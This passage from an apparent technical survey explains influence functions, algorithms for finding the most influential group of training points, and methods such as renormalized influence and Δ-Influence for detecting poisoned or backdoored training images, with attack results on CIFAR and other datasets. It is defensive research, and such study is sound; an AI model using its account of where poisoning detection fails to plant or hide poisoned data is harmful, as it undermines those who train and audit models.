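They then average the result over test examples.

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, used this score to study how the Hessian approximation affects influence estimates. They trained small fully connected networks on 1,617 images of digits. Random initialization also changes a network's output, so they retrained on each of 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds, or about 5,000 times per setting.

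More accurate Hessians gave higher scores. The full Hessian was generally best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's own outputs. Ignoring interactions between layers lowered the score further. K-FAC, which also replaces each layer's curvature with a product of two smaller matrices, scored lowest. Heo and colleagues used a corrected version of K-FAC for their networks, so the Hessian approximation may account for some of the remaining error in their estimates. Deeper networks had lower scores with every method.

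Language models have too many parameters for an exact Hessian, so researchers usually compress the gradients. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this compression on GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Keeping more dimensions of each gradient raised the linear datamodeling score considerably. Approximating the Hessian with far fewer dimensions then gave nearly the same score as using all of them.

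A high linear datamodeling score doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for coherent groups. Summed influence fails to separate the bad and clean groups in the line-fitting example, yet its linear datamodeling score for the slope is a perfect 1. The predicted and actual slopes both fall as a random half of the data contains more bad points, so ranking the halves by either slope gives the same order.

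The score doesn't reflect the problem because random halves almost never exclude the whole cluster. About 82% of them contain four, five or six of the bad points, and only one in 184,756 contains none. In a large dataset, a random half excludes a given cluster of ten points about once in a thousand draws, so a test with 100 subsets would probably include no such half. The error in summed influence is also similar for every random half, as it is for random quarters of a dataset, so it barely affects the ranking.

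Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this case directly by removing a coherent group of sentences from the training data of GPT-2-type models, which ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each sentence in the group contained a chosen grammatical pattern or factual information, and the researchers used retraining to check that the model had learned the pattern or fact from those sentences. They then tested whether the training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed group. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself.

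This experiment tests whether influence can find members of a group, not whether it can predict the effect of removing the group. Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled all gradients to the same length before comparing them. This prevents a few very large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it discards the gradient sizes needed to predict the effect of removal with a sum.

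## Can group influence find a cluster of poisoned or mislabeled points?

An engineer who suspects a particular batch can estimate the effect of removing it and then retrain to check. If the engineer has no suspect batch, the bad points could be any subset of the training data. Researchers often treat the search for them as the most influential subset problem, which means finding the group of k training points whose removal changes a chosen quantity most. A planted cluster is a natural candidate because an attacker plants points to change the model's behavior.

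Summed influence makes the search easy, because the k points with the highest individual scores form the group of size k with the highest estimate. An exact search is much harder. Hu and colleagues note that a variant of the problem in linear regression is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case.

The group with the highest estimated effect may not be the one with the largest actual effect. High rank correlations are only limited evidence against this, because estimates can rank most groups well and still be wrong about the most extreme ones.

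### Why the highest scores can miss a cluster

Hu and colleagues prove that sorting points by influence score can fail even in linear regression, partly because influence underestimates the effect of removing the points with the most leverage. Huang and colleagues give an extreme example, with 1,000 points that follow a downward trend and one outlier at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted slope is nearly 1 with the outlier and nearly −1 without it. But the fitted line passes almost exactly through the outlier, so its influence score is close to zero, and sorting selects an ordinary point instead.

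In linear regression, correcting each influence score for leverage gives the exact effect of removing any one point. Even these exact scores can miss a cluster, because the joint effect of removing similar points can far exceed the sum of their individual effects, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. If a few other points have slightly larger individual effects than the cluster's members, sorting by score selects those points instead of the cluster.

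The opposite problem is cancellation, in which removing a second point undoes part of the effect of removing the first. For example, we can fit a line with an intercept to five points: two at (−1, 0) and one each at (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 20). The quantity of interest is the line's prediction at x = −1.

| Points removed | Prediction at x = −1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | |
| (1, 20) | +0.36 | +0.96 |
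| (0, 2) | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| (1, 20) and (0, 2) | 0.00 | +0.60 |
| (1, 20) and one (−1, 0) | +0.67 | +1.27 |

The points (1, 20) and (0, 2) have the two largest individual effects, so sorting selects them as a pair. Removing both raises the prediction less than removing (1, 20) alone. The actual best pair includes a point at (−1, 0), although removing that point alone lowers the prediction.

Huang and colleagues found that sorting also fails on natural data. They asked whether removing at most 1% of a dataset could reverse the sign of a fitted slope. In a gene-expression dataset from the mouse brain, removing 172 of the 65,539 points reverses the relation between two genes. In a sample of homes in Ames, Iowa, removing three of the 340 homes reverses the relation between pool area and sale price. Sorting by influence or by exact one-point effects found no sign-reversing group in either dataset,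 even though up to 656 points could be removed from the gene data.

### Removing one point at a time

The adaptive greedy algorithm, which Kuschnig and co-authors proposed for this problem in 2021, rescores the data after every removal:

1. Score each remaining point by the effect of removing it.
2. Remove the point with the highest score.
3. Refit the model, and repeat until k points are gone or no removal helps.

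In the five-point example, the algorithm first removes (1, 20). Removing (0, 2) would now lower the prediction, while removing a point at (−1, 0) would raise it, so the algorithm finds the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm solves a class of such two-point problems when the most influential single point belongs to the best pair.

Hu and colleagues also compared the adaptive algorithm with sorting on three tasks: linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network on MNIST. The adaptive algorithm found groups with a larger average effect at every group size tested in all three tasks. Across individual test points, it beat sorting more often than it lost. For the neural network, they averaged the results of five training runs because retraining does not always produce the same model.

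In Huang and colleagues' tests, the adaptive algorithm found the sign-reversing groups in both the gene and housing data. The version that used exact one-point effects was the only method that passed every test. It took 76 seconds on a simulated dataset with 75,000 points and 50 features, compared with 0.05 seconds for sorting by the same effects. That is practical for linear regression, but retraining a large neural network after every removal usually would not be.

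The algorithm can't reverse a wrong choice. Suppose the line-fitting example with ten clean and ten bad points also has two noisy points, at (1, −4) and (1, 2.4). They lie equally far below and above the fitted line, so the slope stays at −0.8. Removing the lower noisy point raises the slope by 0.032, while removing one bad point raises it by 0.019. When searching for ten points, the algorithm therefore removes the noisy point first and then nine bad points. This raises the slope by 0.97, compared with 1.50 for removing all ten bad points.

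The mistake is minor here because a search for eleven points would find the whole cluster. In Hu and colleagues' amplification examples, the algorithm's first choice leads it away from the best group altogether.

### Searching for a whole group

Basu and colleagues search for the group with the highest second-order group influence. Because sorting can't find this group, they give every training point a weight and maximize

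c₁ wᵀa + c₂ wᵀBw,

where w is the vector of weights, a contains the individual scores, B contains an interaction for each pair of points, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the group's size. The original problem allows at most k nonzero weights. Basu and colleagues replace this condition with a limit on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which lets them improve the weights gradually by gradient descent.

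Basu and colleagues tested the method using logistic regression on 20,000 synthetic points, with groups of 10% to 30% of the data. The selected groups had higher second-order influence than groups chosen by sorting or at random, especially when the groups were large. But second-order influence is what the method maximizes, and they report no retraining to check the actual effects. The data also contained no planted bad points, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find them.

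For some linear regression problems, an exact search is possible. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the exact change in a single slope when a group S is removed. For an increase in the slope θ, it is

W(S)/G(S), with W(S) = sum of wᵢ over the group and G(S) = T − sum of cᵢ over the group.

Here wᵢ = xᵢ(θxᵢ − yᵢ) is the point's gradient, cᵢ = xᵢ² is its curvature, and T is the curvature of all the data. This is the Newton step estimate, which is exact for a squared-error loss. The ratio isn't additive, but its top and bottom are, and the algorithm uses this:

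1. Set η to 0.
2. Give each point the score wᵢ + ηcᵢ and select the k highest.
3. Set η to W(S)/G(S) for the selected group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selected group stops changing.

When η is 0, the first selection is the same as sorting by summed influence. Later rounds also favor points with high curvature, because removing them makes the slope easier to change.

The algorithm ends at the best group because step 2 selects the group with the largest value of W(S) − ηG(S). After the first round, η is the actual change for some group. If another group would produce a larger change, its value of W(S) − ηG(S) is positive, so the selected group's value is positive too and its change is also larger than η. Each round therefore improves the result until no group can beat it, which must happen eventually because the number of possible groups is finite.

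In the original example with ten clean and ten bad points, each bad point scores 1.8 in the first round and each clean point scores −1.8. With k = 10, the algorithm selects all the bad points and sets η to 18/(100 − 90) = 1.8. The scores become 18 for the bad points and 0 for the clean ones, so the selection stays the same and the search ends. Sorting would also have found this group, but the two methods give different results once the two noisy points are added.

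| Search for ten points | Points selected | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by summed influence | 9 bad, 1 noisy | +0.97 |
| Sorting by exact one-point effects | 9 bad, 1 noisy | +0.97 |
| Adaptive greedy | 9 bad, 1 noisy | +0.97 |
| Highest second-order group influence | 10 bad | +1.50 |
| Ratio-based search | 10 bad | +1.50 |

The ratio-based search also starts with the noisy point and nine bad points. It then sets η to 0.97, which raises each bad point's score to 10.5 but the noisy point's to only 4.2, so the tenth bad point replaces the noisy one. The second-order group influence estimate is only slightly higher for the right group (0.577) than for the group with the noisy point (0.572).

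Konrad and Kuschnig checked their algorithm against exhaustive search on several designs, with more than 10,000 simulations of each, and it always found the best group. With a million points and k = 100,000, it took less than 0.2 seconds. They also applied it to seven microcredit trials, where the adaptive greedy algorithm usually came close to the largest possible effect but often selected different households. In a trial in Mongolia, an early choice left the greedy algorithm well short of the largest possible effect at larger values of k.

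This is consistent with the good results of Huang and colleagues, who tested only whether removing a small group could reverse a sign. An algorithm can find such a group without finding the most influential one.

The exact search works only for a single slope in a least-squares regression, or for a prediction proportional to that slope. If there are other variables, the analyst must first subtract their effects from x and y, and the guarantee holds only if these adjusted values are kept fixed as points are removed. Logistic regression and neural networks do not have this exact ratio, so extending the method to them would require an approximation.

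### Tests on poisoned data

The search experiments above test whether an algorithm finds influential points, not whether those points are poisoned or mislabeled. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence on mislabeled images, but they added one image at a time and already knew which one it was. Their results support using rescaled influence to score a single suspected point, but don't show whether it can find an unknown cluster.

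Clusters are harder to detect partly because a model can learn to fit them well. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that a well-fitted training point has a small loss and therefore a small gradient. Its influence score can then be low even if the cluster as a whole determines a prediction. Plain influence scores can therefore miss some poisoned points.

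One experiment added 150 images of the digit zero, labeled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained on this data classified every test image of a zero as an airplane. Without the added images, networks split the zeros almost evenly between the two classes, so the added images were clearly responsible. Yet none of the standard influence methods consistently placed them among the five most influential training points, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

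Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected this by scaling every gradient to the same length, which they call renormalization. The five highest-ranked images were then consistently zeros. Their best method also compares the directions of training and test gradients at several points during training. Across attacks on image, speech and text models, it often found all the malicious training points without flagging any clean ones.

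This method looks for inputs with an unusually large number of highly influential training points, so the defender doesn't need to know which test input the attacker targeted. The method requires a set of inputs to check and copies of the model saved during training.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start with one test image that the model misclassifies because of the attack. They calculate each training point's influence on that image, then recalculate it after altering the image, such as by blurring or rotating it, and giving it a random label. The influence of poisoned training points tends to fall sharply after every alteration, while that of clean points changes less consistently. The method flags points whose influence drops by more than a set amount after nearly all the alterations.

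The experiments used 125 to 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. One attack adds a small patch to the images and another spreads a faint pattern across them, and both change the labels. The third, Witches' Brew, makes subtle changes to images and leaves their labels correct. The baseline is plain influence calculated with EK-FAC, a corrected version of K-FAC. In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged images that were poisoned.

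| Dataset and attack | Plain influence: poison found | Precision | Δ-Influence: poison found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
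| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged images. Δ-Influence reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, while plain influence did so in three. Test accuracy barely changed with Δ-Influence.

Δ-Influence still produces many false positives. To find all 500 images with the faint pattern in CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,800, so roughly 3,300 were clean. Plain influence flagged about 17,000, or a third of the training set. Li and colleagues also tuned the detection thresholds on a small validation set, so a defender who can't do this may get worse results.

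Δ-Influence is more precise when it starts from more misclassified test images. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned, it found every image with a patch, and its precision rose from 49% with one test image to 67% with ten. Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable, and it left the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 fully effective.

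How much of a cluster the defender must find depends on the attack. Li and colleagues report that the defender had to remove nearly all the images with the faint pattern, much as most of the change in the line-fitting example comes from removing the last bad point. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images stopped the attack even though they included only 19.4% of the poison. Removing the other 80.6% did not affect the attack's success.

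Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned images caused nearly all the harm. But the flagged set also contained roughly 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have contributed to the effect. Removing only the poisoned images in that set and retraining would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Influential points may be correct

None of these scores measures whether a label is true. In the line-fitting example, the calculations would be identical if the ten "bad" points were correct and the ten "clean" points were mislabeled. Each group fits its own line perfectly, so the engineer needs outside information to decide which group to remove.

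Hammoudeh and Lowd removed highly influential images from unpoisoned data and retrained the models. The retrained models misclassified the chosen test image more often than models retrained after random removals. In that experiment, the highly influential images were legitimate examples that the model needed to classify the test image correctly.

A backdoor is a pattern, such as a patch, that an attacker teaches a model to associate with a particular output. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature without assumptions about the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they develop a detection method whose guarantees no longer apply if a natural feature is stronger.

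Rare examples pose the same problem in ordinary data. In a sample of about 130 birds, Huang and colleagues found that removing one saltmarsh sparrow reverses the estimated relation between head length and another body measurement. The record could contain a typing error or describe a bird of another species, but it could also be correct.
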